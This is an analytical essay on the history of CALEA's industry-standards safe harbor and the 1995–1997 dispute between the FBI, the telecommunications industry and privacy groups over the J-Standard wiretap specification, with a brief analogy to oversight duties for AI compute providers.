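# CALEA's industry-standards safe harbor and the dispute over the J-Standard

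## What CALEA required of telephone companies

In the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, the U.S. Congress required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap them. Congress listed four things a network must be able to do and left the engineering to the industry, whose committee published a technical standard, J-STD-025 (the J-Standard), in December 1997. The FBI complained that the standard gave police too little, while privacy groups thought it gave them too much. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, added several of the capabilities the FBI wanted, but a federal appeals court threw out part of that decision in 2000.

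Much of the fight turned on a few phrases in the Act. They make sense only against the wiretap law that Congress already had.

### Two kinds of surveillance order

American law treats what people say on the telephone (call content) differently from the numbers they dial. An officer who wants call content needs a Title III order, named after a part of the 1968 federal crime statute. According to Judge Tatel (2000) in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, the appeals court ruling on the J-Standard, the officer must show that ordinary investigative methods have failed, or look likely to fail or to be too dangerous. The officer must also show probable cause to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of a list of crimes, that the tap will pick up conversations about that crime, and that the line is used in the crime or is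 one the suspect commonly uses.

Federal agents also need approval from a senior Justice Department official before they ask a court for an order, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by Congress's technical advisers. An order normally lasts 30 days, and the agents must try not to record innocent conversations.

Numbers are much easier to get. A pen register records the numbers of outgoing calls, and a trap and trace device records the numbers of incoming ones, much as caller ID does. The same rules govern both, so "pen register order" can refer to an order for either. To get one, an officer need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The statute requires the judge to approve a properly certified request, and no judge was known ever to have refused one, according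 to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), a law-journal article in favor of stronger privacy rules. This low standard goes back to *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the numbers a caller dials.

In most cases, police need probable cause to collect a signal that counts as content, but only a signature if it counts as number-like information. Pen register orders are accordingly more common than wiretaps. The Justice Department's agencies alone carried out 3,414 pen register orders in 1995, while state and federal judges together approved 1,149 wiretaps in 1996.

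### How new networks got in the way of wiretaps

For decades, tapping a telephone meant physically attaching a listening device to the circuit that served its number. AT&T ran most of the system and set its technical standards, so the circuits were much the same everywhere. Police and the local telephone monopoly worked out any problems together.

The 1984 break-up of AT&T ended that uniformity, and competing companies began installing different equipment on different schedules. Computers replaced electrical switches. A customer could now have the telephone company's central office forward incoming calls to another number, and a tap on the customer's own wire would miss those calls. With speed dialing, the customer pressed one or two keys and the switch supplied the rest of the number, so a device on the line could not record it in full. Cellular telephones had no wire to tap, so police had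 to go through the company's switch, which could handle only a limited number of taps at once.

In March 1994, FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that an informal survey had found 91 cases in which such obstacles had kept agencies from fully carrying out surveillance orders. Some people still doubted there was a problem, so the FBI went back to the agencies and returned in April with 183 cases, including the first 91. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the bill, sorts the cases by type. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) later explained each type in plain words.

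| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cellular system had too little capacity for simultaneous taps | 54 |
| Cellular company could not capture dialed digits at the same time as the audio | 33 |
| Speed dialing, voice dialing or call waiting hid the number dialed | 20 |
| Company could not give access to the suspect's voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding hid the number dialed | 10 |
| Company could not separate the suspect's calls from others on a shared business system | 8 |
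| Cellular company could not intercept long-distance calls | 4 |
| Other | 42 |

Calling the 183 cases blocked wiretaps, as people often do, slightly overstates the problem. The committee listed them as "problems encountered", and they include pen registers as well as taps on conversations. The FBI gave Congress the details on condition that they stay confidential, so outsiders could not check them. Nearly 30 percent of the cases concerned a shortage of capacity, which a company can fix by buying more equipment. *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps, although some investigations had run late and agencies had not pursued some orders.

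At a hearing in August 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy asked Roy Neel, president of the local telephone companies' trade association, whether police would soon lose much of their ability to wiretap. Neel conceded that for a number of new services "that is probably true." The evidence supports the claim that police faced a real and growing difficulty, though it does not show that wiretapping had stopped working.

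Since 1970, telephone companies had been required to help with a tap once a court ordered one, but nobody had litigated whether they also had to design their systems so that a tap was possible. The companies and the FBI had set up a joint committee to look for solutions, but membership was voluntary and nobody could enforce its recommendations. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies would not spend their own money without a legal mandate that also bound their competitors, which CALEA then imposed.

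### The four capabilities

Section 103 of the Act requires four general functions, called the assistance capability requirements. A single telephone call can illustrate all four. Suppose police have a Title III order for a suspect's home line, which the suspect has forwarded to an apartment across town. An associate calls the home number, and the suspect answers at the apartment.

1. The carrier must be able to pick out this call and let police hear it as it happens, "to the exclusion of any other communications". A neighbor's call running through the same switch has to stay out. The forwarding is no excuse: the House Judiciary Committee wrote that once a forwarded call reaches the system of the subscriber's carrier, that carrier has to isolate it.
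2. The carrier must be able to give police the call-identifying information, such as the associate's number and the number of the apartment, so far as it is "reasonably available" to the carrier. The information has to come before, during or immediately after the call, unless police accept a later time, and in a form that lets agents match it to the right conversation.
3. The carrier must be able to deliver both in a format that can travel over a line the government has leased to somewhere off the carrier's premises, such as a police listening room. It need not translate the signal. If the call is digital at the point of interception, the carrier may hand over the digital signal, and police must work out whether it is voice, fax or data.
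4. The tap must be unobtrusive, so that neither man notices it, and the carrier must protect both the secrecy of the tap and the privacy of everything police have no authority to receive.

The fourth requirement matters most when the police hold only a pen register order. The carrier should then give them the numbers but not the voices. Under such an order, the call-identifying information also may not reveal the suspect's location, except to the extent that the telephone number itself does. A separate section guards against remote control by requiring a carrier employee to switch on any tap inside the carrier's switching premises.

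These duties apply to telecommunications carriers, companies that carry communications for the public for hire. Congress excluded private networks and "information services" such as e-mail and, at the time, internet access. Earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee took to mean every business and institution in the country. The law also makes an exception for calls that customers encrypt themselves. The government agreed to reimburse some of the carriers' costs.

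All four requirements describe results a carrier must achieve. Congress barred law enforcement agencies from demanding any particular design or blocking a new service, so someone else had to turn the requirements into specifications for switches. Congress let the industry try first by creating a safe harbor, which treats a carrier that follows a recognized standard as complying with the law.

### Four nouns and an undefined phrase

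That attempt ran into trouble mainly over the second requirement. Congress defined call-identifying information as dialing or signaling information that "identifies the origin, direction ..." of a communication that a subscriber makes or receives, but it did not define those four terms.

For the forwarded call they work well enough. On the reading the industry later wrote into the J-Standard, each noun means a telephone number. The origin is the associate's number, the destination is the home number he dialed, the direction is the number to which the switch redirected him, and the termination is the number where someone finally answered. (The last two are both the apartment's number here, an early hint that the nouns overlap.)

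Suppose that during the call, a tone tells the suspect that a second caller is waiting. He puts the associate on hold, talks to the new caller, then joins all three into one conversation. It is unclear whether the first call reaches a "termination" when the associate is put on hold, and whether the waiting tone is part of the second call's "origin", given that it contains no number. An engineer who takes these terms to mean telephone numbers will leave all of this out. An investigator who wants to know who was on the line at each moment will say that the tone and the hold signal are plainly "signaling information" about where a communication comes from and where it ends. The statute's text gives some support to both readings.

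Digits pressed after a call connects are also hard to classify. If a suspect calls his bank and keys in an account number, he presses the same buttons he uses to dial, but the digits are a message to the bank. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that tones meant for the recipient's equipment do not count as call-identifying information. But when a caller dials a long-distance service and then enters the number he wants to reach, the digits he enters after connecting do route a call. The committee's explanation of the term covers origin and destination but not direction or termination, and it does not address this case.

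The phrase "reasonably available" was no clearer. In its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998), the FCC observed that the Act does not specify how to interpret the phrase and that the legislative history offers little additional guidance. That guidance comes from the House Judiciary Committee, which wrote that a carrier need not modify its system to make information available. This helps with information the network never produces, but less with a signal that exists briefly inside a switch and is not saved. The FCC also had to ask whether cost should count, and it expected the answer to vary from carrier to carrier because their equipment varied. Such variation would make it harder to write one standard for the whole industry.

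The phrase limits only the second requirement, not the one for call content, so how a signal was classified mattered to carriers as well as suspects.

### Congress's aims and the penalty for missing them

The House Judiciary Committee said the bill balanced three policies: keeping a "narrowly focused" ability to carry out authorized taps, protecting privacy as technology became more revealing, and not holding back new services. It meant the four requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling". Freeh had testified that the FBI wanted to preserve the status quo, with "no more and no less access to information" than police had in the past. The committee told industry, police and the FCC to read the requirements narrowly.

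This was clear as a political promise but less clear as an instruction to engineers, because police access had depended on what happened to pass along a copper wire. That baseline was hard to apply to a conference call that the switch kept going after the suspect had left. The FBI could argue that hearing the remaining parties restored access police had lost, while a carrier could argue that police had never had that access.

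Carriers had until October 25, 1998, four years after the Act became law, to meet the requirements. After that a court could order a carrier or manufacturer to comply, but only if police had no reasonable alternative and compliance was reasonably achievable with available technology. The court could also fine the company up to $10,000 a day.

### Who took part

The Attorney General was to represent law enforcement at every level, and delegated this role to the FBI in February 1995. The bureau set up a liaison unit of 70 to 80 people to deal with the industry. It also had to estimate how many simultaneous taps each area would need. The Justice Department stayed involved as the FBI's parent agency and legal counsel.

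The carriers had to comply and, for most new equipment, pay for compliance. They depended on the manufacturers that built the switches, and Congress required those manufacturers to supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), an accredited standards body that also represented manufacturers, provided the forum for writing the standard in its subcommittee TR45.2.

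The FCC decided who counted as a carrier, could extend the deadline and heard complaints that a standard was deficient. Congress let any person bring such a complaint, so privacy groups could formally challenge a standard. The most active groups were the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. Jerry Berman, then head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had testified at both 1994 hearings on the subject.

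### The question for compute providers

A similar division of labor could arise in the governance of artificial intelligence. Compute providers, such as cloud companies, own large numbers of AI chips and rent out their use. An oversight duty would legally require them to be able to assist public authorities, for example by identifying a customer who is training a very large AI model, or by stopping that customer's work when a lawful order requires it. A legislature could state such duties only in general terms, as Congress did in section 103, and would need people with engineering knowledge to work out the details. The history of CALEA bears on whether the industry can do this under a safe harbor without writing too weak a standard, and without the government using the process to obtain powers the legislature never granted.

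## How the safe harbor in section 107 works

Section 107 of CALEA (47 U.S.C. 1006) contains the safe harbor, along with procedures for challenging a standard and extending the deadline.

### The procedure

As a first step, section 107 requires the Attorney General, in coordination with other federal, state and local agencies, to consult the industry's associations and standards bodies, representatives of telephone users, and state utility commissions. This duty is fairly weak because the Attorney General can make requests but has no vote on the standards, and the industry does not have to accept what police ask for.

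Next, an industry association or standards body adopts technical requirements. They must be publicly available, and the body must adopt them "to meet the requirements of section 103". Congress did not require accreditation, a balanced membership or a minimum majority vote. In May 1998, for example, a subcommittee of a trade association published its own specification for paging companies. The association told the FCC that a company offering one-way paging could comply by giving police a duplicate of the suspect's pager, known as a cloned pager.

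A carrier that follows such a standard "shall be found to be in compliance" with the four requirements. A court therefore compares the carrier's equipment with the standard rather than with the much vaguer words of section 103. Manufacturers get the same protection for their duty to supply carriers with the necessary features.

The safe harbor covers only the capability requirements. A carrier that follows the standard can still break the separate rules on how many taps its network must be able to handle at once and on having an employee switch on each tap. It must also still help with individual court orders under the older wiretap law, which the House Judiciary Committee wanted judges to keep applying as before.

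If the industry issues no standard, or if a government agency "or any other person" believes the standard is deficient, that agency or person can file a deficiency petition with the FCC. Congress did not define "deficient", so a petitioner can argue that a standard gives police too little or too much. The FCC may then set technical requirements by rule, after public notice and comment. Its requirements must:

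1. meet the assistance capability requirements by cost-effective methods;
2. protect the privacy and security of communications that police have no authority to intercept;
3. minimize the cost of compliance for residential telephone customers;
4. serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services;
5. give carriers a reasonable time and reasonable conditions for moving to the new standard, and define their obligations in the meantime.

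Congress added the references to cost late. The House Judiciary Committee's version of the bill required the FCC to meet the capability requirements, protect privacy and encourage new services, with a separate clause on the transition. It had no references to cost-effective methods, residential customers or state utility commissions. Two members of the committee, Don Edwards and Rick Boucher, wrote that they had worked out a compromise over who should pay and expected it to reach the full House as an amendment. The cost factors probably came from the same negotiations. Congress did not rank the five factors, although they can easily conflict. For example, the cheapest way to deliver a piece of information may also expose the most private material.

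Finally, a carrier can ask the FCC for more time to comply for equipment that it installs, or proposes to install, before the capability requirements take effect in October 1998. The FCC must first consult the Attorney General, and may grant the request if the carrier cannot reasonably comply using the technology available by the deadline. An extension lasts two years at most and covers only the part of the business that uses the equipment, but the carrier can apply more than once.

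### What Congress left out

Nobody has to approve the standard before it takes effect. The FCC becomes involved only if someone petitions, and it can limit its review to the disputed points. In 1998 the FCC declined to reexamine the uncontested parts of the J-Standard, reasoning that manufacturers could then build on the work already done. This saved time, but it also means that a flaw will stay in a standard unless someone notices it and has the money and expertise to file a petition.

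The five factors also bind only the FCC. An industry committee must write its standard to meet the requirements of section 103, which include protecting the privacy of communications that police may not intercept. But it need not consider residential telephone bills or show that its methods are cost-effective.

Carriers do not have to follow the standard. The FCC's September 1998 order extending the compliance deadline appeared to require every carrier to install the core features of the J-Standard, but two months later the FCC clarified that a carrier could instead develop its own solution, as long as that solution met section 103. Such a carrier gives up the automatic finding of compliance, so it has to justify its engineering under the statute's general wording.

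Congress allowed carriers to introduce a new service before any standard exists for it, but they must still provide police with the four capabilities.

Congress also gave the FCC no deadline for deciding a deficiency petition, although section 109 gives it a year to decide whether compliance is reasonably achievable for a particular piece of equipment. The lack of a deadline mattered in July 1997, when the cellular companies' trade association told the FCC that the drafting committee had deadlocked and asked it to adopt the draft standard. The FCC declined to act while the committee was still voting. Wheeler (1997), the association's president, complained in *Testimony of Thomas E. Wheeler* that "the compliance clock continues to tick". When the FCC disposed of the petition in late 1998, the request was moot because the industry had already published the J-Standard.

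### One carrier in three situations

Suppose a cellular company installed a new switch in 1997, and the capability requirements are now in force. Police have a Title III order for a customer who often makes conference calls. They want a signal whenever a participant goes on hold or drops off, and the switch does not send one.

In the first case, a published standard does not call for this signal, nobody has challenged the standard, and the company follows it. A court must then find the company in compliance. Police bear the risk, because they have to do without the signal unless they persuade the FCC to add it, and even then the FCC would have to give carriers time to adapt. The company still has to make sure its switch does everything the standard specifies.

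An informal objection from the FBI should not change this result. AirTouch, a wireless company, told the FCC that the FBI had long given the impression that cloned pagers were good enough and had only recently said they were not. As of November 1998, nobody had filed a petition about the paging standard. Under the text of section 107, a paging company that followed the standard was still protected, though it might well have hesitated to build more equipment on that basis.

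Congress did not say whether the safe harbor survives while the FCC is considering a petition against the standard. I think the better reading is that it does, because the House Judiciary Committee wrote of the FCC setting aside or supplanting a standard, which implies that the standard counts until then. The Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to leave the J-Standard in effect while it considered their petition, so they apparently saw no urgent need to suspend it.

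One could argue against this reading, because a standard adopted "to meet the requirements of section 103" might be one that is intended to meet them or one that actually does. If Congress meant the latter, a standard that falls short never protected anybody. The House Judiciary Committee described the safe harbor as covering standards "designed in good faith" to implement the requirements, which supports the first interpretation. The FCC wrote in 1998 that a standard would have to include everything the agency ultimately found section 103 to require, but it also proposed to give carriers extra time for any additions.

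While a challenge is pending, the company probably faces no penalty for having followed the standard. Its main risk is having to pay for a second round of changes, and its manufacturer may have to redesign the software. Police go without the signal until the FCC decides. If the company waited for the outcome before building anything, it would not be following the standard and would lose the protection.

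If there is no standard, most of the risk shifts to the company. It must still give police the four capabilities, and it has to work out with its manufacturer questions such as whether a hold signal is call-identifying information. If it gets the answer wrong, a court can order it to comply and fine it. The company has some protection beyond the usual limits on enforcement orders. The court must consider good faith when it sets a date for compliance, and fines start only after the order.

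The satellite telephone company Iridium told the FCC that it had spent four years studying what CALEA meant for its system and discussing possible solutions with the government, but that law enforcement officials would not confirm in writing that its approach complied. A trade association for mobile radio companies began writing a standard partly because it feared its members would otherwise face enforcement actions.

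A carrier without a standard cannot get relief under section 109 by arguing that uncertainty about the requirements makes compliance unachievable. The Center for Democracy and Technology made this argument on carriers' behalf, and the FCC rejected it because a decision under section 109 presupposes that the requirements are settled. The carrier would have to ask for an extension under section 107 instead.

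### Why the industry wrote the first draft

Letting the industry draft the standards first served the House Judiciary Committee's aim of not holding back new services. Early versions of the legislation would have barred any service that police could not tap. The committee wrote that the final approach would give companies "whose competitive future depends on innovation" a key role in interpreting the requirements. These companies knew what their switches could do and had a strong reason to look for ways to comply that would not delay their next product.

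The committee also wanted the process to be more open. It noted that the old private deals between police and the local telephone monopoly had escaped public knowledge and legislative oversight. A published standard, with any dispute going to a public FCC proceeding, would make the arrangements public. However, Congress did not require the drafting to be public, only the finished standard.

Congress was letting private bodies give meaning to a law, which also raised a constitutional question. The committee cited earlier court decisions upholding similar arrangements, including a 1908 Supreme Court decision about a railway association that set the standard height of freight-car drawbars, the bars that couple cars together. It added that the delegation in CALEA was appropriate because carriers did not have to follow the industry's standard and the FCC could replace it.

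Both features are weaker than they sound. A carrier can build its own solution, but Iridium's experience suggests that it is hard to get anyone to confirm the solution is good enough. Wheeler also warned that costs would "spiral out of control" if carriers complied in non-standard ways. The FCC can replace a standard, but only after a petition. The comparison with railways is also loose, because a drawbar standard mainly has to make cars fit together, while a wiretap standard partly determines what police can learn about people.

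The arrangement fits closely with section 103(b), which bars law enforcement agencies from dictating designs. Letting the FBI write a binding specification would have largely defeated that rule. Section 107 instead leaves the FBI two options, persuading the industry during consultation and petitioning the FCC afterward. Because the FCC is not a law enforcement agency, section 103(b) does not stop it from setting technical requirements. Judge Tatel later described the industry as getting the "first crack" at the standard.

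However, the line between a function and a design is not always clear. The FBI could say that a hold signal is information it needs, and that engineers may produce it however they like. But a carrier whose switch has no such signal would have to change the switch's software, and might reasonably feel that the FBI was designing its product.

### What each side had to gain

Carriers had a financial reason to keep the standard narrow. The House Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the industry would pay to make new equipment comply with specifications the industry itself wrote, and that the cost would depend largely on their details. But carriers also wanted certainty and would have gained little from a standard so narrow that the FCC was bound to overturn it, so their best outcome was the cheapest standard that could survive a petition to the FCC.

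The industry had less reason to resist demands that were intrusive but cheap to meet. The J-Standard included information about the location of cellular telephones. The TIA told the FCC that it was unclear whether CALEA required this, but defended the feature as a reasonable compromise with law enforcement and pointed out that carriers already had the information. Industry drafting was therefore a better safeguard against expensive demands than against intrusive ones. Privacy groups could file a petition, but only after the industry and the FBI had reached their compromise.

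Manufacturers could charge carriers a reasonable price for new features, so they probably cared less than carriers about keeping the standard short and more about having a single, stable one that they could build into products for many customers.

The FBI had reason to ask for a lot. The government had to pay to modify equipment installed by January 1, 1995, or generally leave it alone until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. For later equipment the carrier usually paid, so an extra feature cost the FBI little. A failed petition also carried no penalty. Edwards and Boucher had worried about this sort of "goldplating", and about the reverse, companies getting the government to pay for upgrading their networks.

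The approaching deadline initially strengthened the FBI's position. According to Wheeler, both sides recognized that the industry would need about two years to build equipment to a finished standard. To meet the October 1998 deadline, the industry needed a standard by about October 1996. After that, each month of argument made it more likely that carriers would reach the deadline with nothing to install. Carriers were also still buying equipment that they might later have to modify at their own expense, and the number of wireless customers had grown from 16 million to over 50 million in three years.

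A carrier in this position might accept a few doubtful features in return for a settled standard. Wheeler alleged that the FBI exploited this pressure by repeatedly threatening to seek enforcement orders and to challenge the standard as deficient unless it got everything it wanted. Wheeler was speaking for one side and was asking Congress for more time. Threatening to file a petition was not improper in itself, since Congress had given every agency the right to file one.

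The pressure worked only if carriers believed the deadline would hold. If no carrier could comply in time, the FCC could hardly refuse an extension, and further delay would mainly hurt the police. Carriers still could not safely stall on purpose, because a court could act against a company that could have complied if it had started promptly. But the government had been late as well. Several companies and associations told the FCC that they needed to know how many simultaneous taps to plan for to finish the capability standards, and that the government had published those figures almost two and a half years late.

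In September 1998, about six weeks before the deadline, the FCC found that no carrier could reasonably comply in time and extended the date to June 30, 2000 for all carriers in the same position as the applicants. By then the FBI had lost much of its leverage. After the industry published the J-Standard in December 1997, carriers could qualify for the safe harbor by meeting that standard, and the FBI became the side that needed the FCC to act.

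## How the industry standard was written and voted on, 1995–1997

TIA's subcommittee TR45.2 began drafting in early 1995, within months of CALEA's passage. Wheeler told Congress that an average of 40 to 50 people from carriers and manufacturers met for at least a week each month over the next two and a half years, at locations across North America. They needed a single standard that dozens of manufacturers could implement in several dozen existing lines of equipment and in future ones.

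The FBI asked to take part, and TIA agreed. Police representatives attended every meeting. By October 1995 the group had a draft of more than 170 pages, which covered how to tap forwarded calls and how to report the numbers dialed to and from a suspect's telephone.

Wheeler complained that the police made no significant technical contribution until the spring of 1996. But according to the FCC, the industry had asked the FBI to describe the connection it wanted between a carrier's network and police equipment. In *Testimony of Matthew J. Flanigan* (1997), TIA's president said that participants often put off decisions in 1995 and early 1996 while they waited for this description and for the FBI's late figures on simultaneous taps.

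### The FBI's rival document

In April 1996 the FBI began circulating its Electronic Surveillance Interface (ESI), which set out what information carriers should send to the police and in what form. Some of the demands were strict. The FBI wanted information within 500 milliseconds, for example, but Wheeler said some switches took several times longer to react to dialed digits.

The FBI could not legally require any particular design, so the ESI was formally a recommendation. According to Wheeler, however, the bureau promoted it to companies as a "safe harbor". It could not have been one, because no standards body had adopted it and it was not publicly available. The FBI distributed it under a notice restricting its use and, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *FBI Surveillance Demands Rejected on Privacy Grounds* (1996), refused a privacy group's formal request to see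 a copy.

After widespread criticism from companies, the FBI submitted the ESI to TR45.2 as a "contribution" to the standard. Engineers then had to reconcile it line by line with their own draft. Wheeler called this "hijacking the standards process". That seems too strong, because Congress had told law enforcement to consult the standards bodies, and submitting a proposal is an ordinary way to do that.

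Warren (1997), the head of the FBI's CALEA section, described the government in *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)* as "the end-user customer" that had to state its requirements. The comparison is partly apt because only the police would use these features, but customers normally pay for what they ask for, and the FBI mostly would not pay.

### How the committee judged each demand

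According to Wheeler, TR45.2 decided to include requirements in the ESI if they had "a basis in CALEA and a clear legislative expression" and to reject any that lacked clear authority.

Neel (1997), speaking for the local telephone companies in *Testimony of Roy Neel*, said that the draft standard covered over 90 percent of the functions the FBI had requested in the ESI. Kitchen (1997), president of a trade association for newer wireless carriers, put the figure at 90 percent in *Written Testimony of Jay Kitchen*. Both are industry estimates that count every function equally, although the FBI cared enough about the missing ones to hold up the whole standard. Neel and Flanigan counted eleven missing items, and Kitchen counted ten. The FBI later cut its list to nine items, which became known as the punch list.

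One rejected demand was for a message whenever someone joined or left a conference call, which the FBI said it needed as evidence. The committee replied that joining or leaving an existing call has nothing to do with routing it. Carriers did not use the information for billing, and the existing standard for wireless networks did not provide for collecting it. Wheeler conceded that the feature would have "investigative value" but said CALEA did not cover it.

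The companies that applied the test had a financial stake in the result. Neel relayed manufacturers' estimates that software for the draft standard would cost $240 million to $620 million on the three main types of landline switch alone. The punch list would add $217 million to $602 million. When TIA put the extra features to a vote at several meetings, companies broadly rejected them, citing cost and privacy as well as a lack of legal authority.

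The FBI's reading of the statute also kept changing. By Wheeler's account, the bureau first argued that "call-identifying information" meant any signal within a carrier's network, then moved to narrower definitions, such as any signal a caller could perceive. The cellular companies' association convened what Wheeler described as legal summits to settle the definition, without success. The engineers could work out how to produce a signal, but they had no authority to decide whether Congress had required it.

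### The bargain over location

The committee departed from its test when it dealt with the location of cellular telephones. In the ESI, the FBI asked for a message whenever a suspect "changes location" or moves between systems, if that information was available at the intercept access point. This is the place in the network where the carrier collects information for the police. The Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that a telephone would then report its position whenever it was switched on, even if nobody was using it.

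On September 19, 1996, a TIA engineering committee rejected the FBI's proposal by a reported vote of 17 to 0. The trade reporter Gregson (1996) wrote that the committee had refused to add the ESI to the standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology said the committee had refused to turn the wireless network into a tracking system, and called the vote "a significant victory for privacy".

The victory was partial, because the industry kept working through the ESI that fall and winter and eventually agreed to report a telephone's location at the beginning and end of each call. Flanigan called this a compromise and acknowledged that many participants thought even this exceeded CALEA. FBI director Freeh had told Congress in 1994 that the bureau had no intention of acquiring tracking information, so the feature hardly had the clear basis in the legislation that the committee demanded elsewhere.

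Speaking for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Dempsey said in *CALEA Implementation* (1997) that the industry had never agreed that CALEA required location information but "put it in the standard" anyway. The companies hoped that concessions would persuade the FBI to accept the rest of the draft, and this one placed little burden on them. *EFF/EPIC/ACLU Comments to FCC* (1998) pointed out that wireless carriers would need to be able to locate callers for emergency services regardless.

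Packet-mode communications raised a similar problem because each data packet carries both an address and a piece of the message. The draft let carriers hand over whole packets even when the police had only a pen register order, on the understanding that the police would ignore the content. Dempsey said the industry and the FBI had assumed, "apparently with little study", that carriers could not separate the address from the content. The Telecommunications Industry Association (1998) replied that existing networks often lacked the technology to do so and that carriers had no business reason to develop it.

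The companies compromised on location by giving the police part of what they had asked for, but this did not stop the FBI from opposing the draft.

### The spring 1997 ballot

In early 1997, TR45.2 decided to seek approval of the draft as a full national standard under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private organization that accredits American standards bodies. This opened the vote, which began in March, to police agencies and privacy groups as well as companies.

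The FBI told police agencies around the country that the draft was a "disaster" and urged them to vote against it. A sheriff in Florida attached the FBI's letter asking him to file comments, according to *Reply Comments* by the privacy groups ACLU, EPIC and EFF.

Flanigan gave the subcommittee these figures for the ballot:

- TIA received 65 ballots.
- At least 34 came from state and local bodies that had never before taken part in the process.
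- Twenty-eight of the "no" votes from these bodies were identical and used the same 74-page statement of opposition that the FBI had submitted.
- Only three companies filed negative comments, and all three objected only to the location compromise, which they thought violated CALEA.

Law enforcement opposed the draft unanimously, so the newcomers' votes alone could form a majority against it. Industry supported the draft nearly unanimously, but TIA could not claim the consensus it needed for a national standard.

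The FBI plainly organized this vote, and the identical statements suggest that many agencies relied on its analysis instead of doing their own. That does not make the ballots improper, because a sheriff's department that carries out wiretaps has an interest in what carriers will deliver, and few departments could have sent an engineer to a week of meetings every month. The industry had also chosen a procedure that let these agencies vote.

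In early 1997 the FBI also asked for TIA's ANSI accreditation to be revoked, a move that is harder to defend. Revocation would have ended TIA's power to issue national standards on any subject. Flanigan called the challenge unprecedented and completely unwarranted, and said that it "greatly polarized" the two sides before the FBI withdrew it after nearly two months. The challenge threatened TIA's wider business more than the safe harbor, which did not depend on accreditation.

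### The October 1997 hearing

After the spring ballot, TR45.2 revised the draft again. It made several changes the FBI had recommended but added nothing from the punch list, and the industry sent the new version out for a vote in the fall. On October 23, while voting was under way, the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime held a hearing to find out why CALEA had stalled.

Warren told the subcommittee that the FBI had liked the earlier drafts but withdrew its support when "critical requirements" were removed, according to RCR Wireless' *Congress Questions Industry, FBI on Lack of CALEA Progress*. The industry said it had considered these features and voted them down because the law did not require them. Both accounts could be true, since the committee had been merging parts of the ESI into its draft and might later have removed some. Warren also said that the FBI would challenge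 the new draft if it passed.

*Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold*, a trade-press article by Gregson, quoted FBI spokesman Barry Smith's answer to the complaint that the bureau had recruited voters. Smith said that CALEA affected state and local agencies as well as federal ones, and "I truly believe their voices should be heard."

In written testimony, Warren said that several major manufacturers were already developing equipment that met law enforcement's requirements and expected to have it ready by the October 1998 deadline or shortly afterward. Questioned by the subcommittee, Warren said at least three of the "five or six" manufacturers the FBI had talked to would meet the deadline, but would not name them in public because of nondisclosure agreements. A lawyer for Motorola said her company was not one of them.

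If Warren was right, the committee's position was weaker than it looked, because the FBI could get some of what it wanted directly from manufacturers. Flanigan, who represented the manufacturers, doubted that any of them would build features this complex without a standard, because their systems might not work together.

The subcommittee leaned toward the industry. Its chairman, Bill McCollum, said that the FBI seemed to have used the system "legitimately to stuff the ballot box", and nobody at the hearing appears to have identified any voting rule the FBI had broken. McCollum did not want to postpone the compliance deadline, but he told government officials that the lack of a standard might force Congress to do so.

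The hearing put some pressure on the FBI. The bureau had excluded manufacturers from meetings for several months, but the week before the hearing it contacted TIA and offered to negotiate in good faith. Flanigan said manufacturers had met FBI management more often in that week than in the previous four months, and gave the hearing much of the credit. A working committee of technical representatives from both sides had also begun to discuss what Warren called the "relatively few outstanding issues".

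Flanigan had heard similar offers in 1995 and wanted a guarantee that companies would not be fined if the new talks failed. Looking back, he thought TIA should have adopted the features the industry agreed on and told the FBI to take any objection to the FCC. Instead, TIA had accepted "repeated FBI requests for more consultation, more meetings, and more drafts".

### Two ballots in the fall

Accounts of the fall vote seem to contradict each other. Gregson reported suggestions in the industry that the police had solicited 186 "no" votes to overwhelm 26 industry votes in favor. The FCC wrote that only industry bodies could vote and that they approved the draft unanimously.

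Flanigan's testimony offers a likely explanation. The industry had put the revised draft to two votes at once. It repeated the public ballot, although Flanigan did not expect a different result, and began a private vote on adopting the same text as an interim standard under TIA's own rules. An interim standard lasts three years, and ANSI regards it as a trial standard. TIA ran the private vote jointly with Committee T1, a separate telecommunications standards committee. No police agency belonged to either body, so none could vote in it.

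The 186 to 26 result therefore probably comes from the public ballot, and the unanimous result from the private vote. The 26 favorable votes are also about as many as the companies would be expected to cast, since at most 31 of the 65 spring ballots came from voters other than the new state and local ones.

The date of the 186 to 26 defeat is uncertain. RCR Wireless reported that law enforcement had rejected two drafts by the time of the hearing and that a third was out for a vote, which would place the defeat before October 23. But Flanigan, Wheeler and Neel all described one earlier ballot, in the spring, and a second that was still open. They were directly involved, so their account is probably more reliable. The vote count came from unnamed people in the industry. Smith responded by defending the agencies' right to take part, and Gregson reported no objection to the number.

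If the figures are roughly right, opposing ballots rose from a few dozen to 186 within months. The FBI could apparently find more voters whenever it needed them, while only a limited number of companies had a stake in the standard.

TIA and Committee T1 published the interim standard in December 1997 as the J-Standard. In March 1998, the Department of Justice announced in *DOJ, FBI Seek to Improve Telecom Industry Standards on CALEA* that the standard did not fully preserve law enforcement's abilities and that the FCC should add to it.

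### Whether privacy groups had a voice

EPIC, the EFF and the ACLU told the FCC in May 1998 that they "did not have an effective voice" in the drafting, which they said was effectively open only to the industry and law enforcement. They wanted the FCC to reject both the J-Standard and the punch list and start again in a public proceeding.

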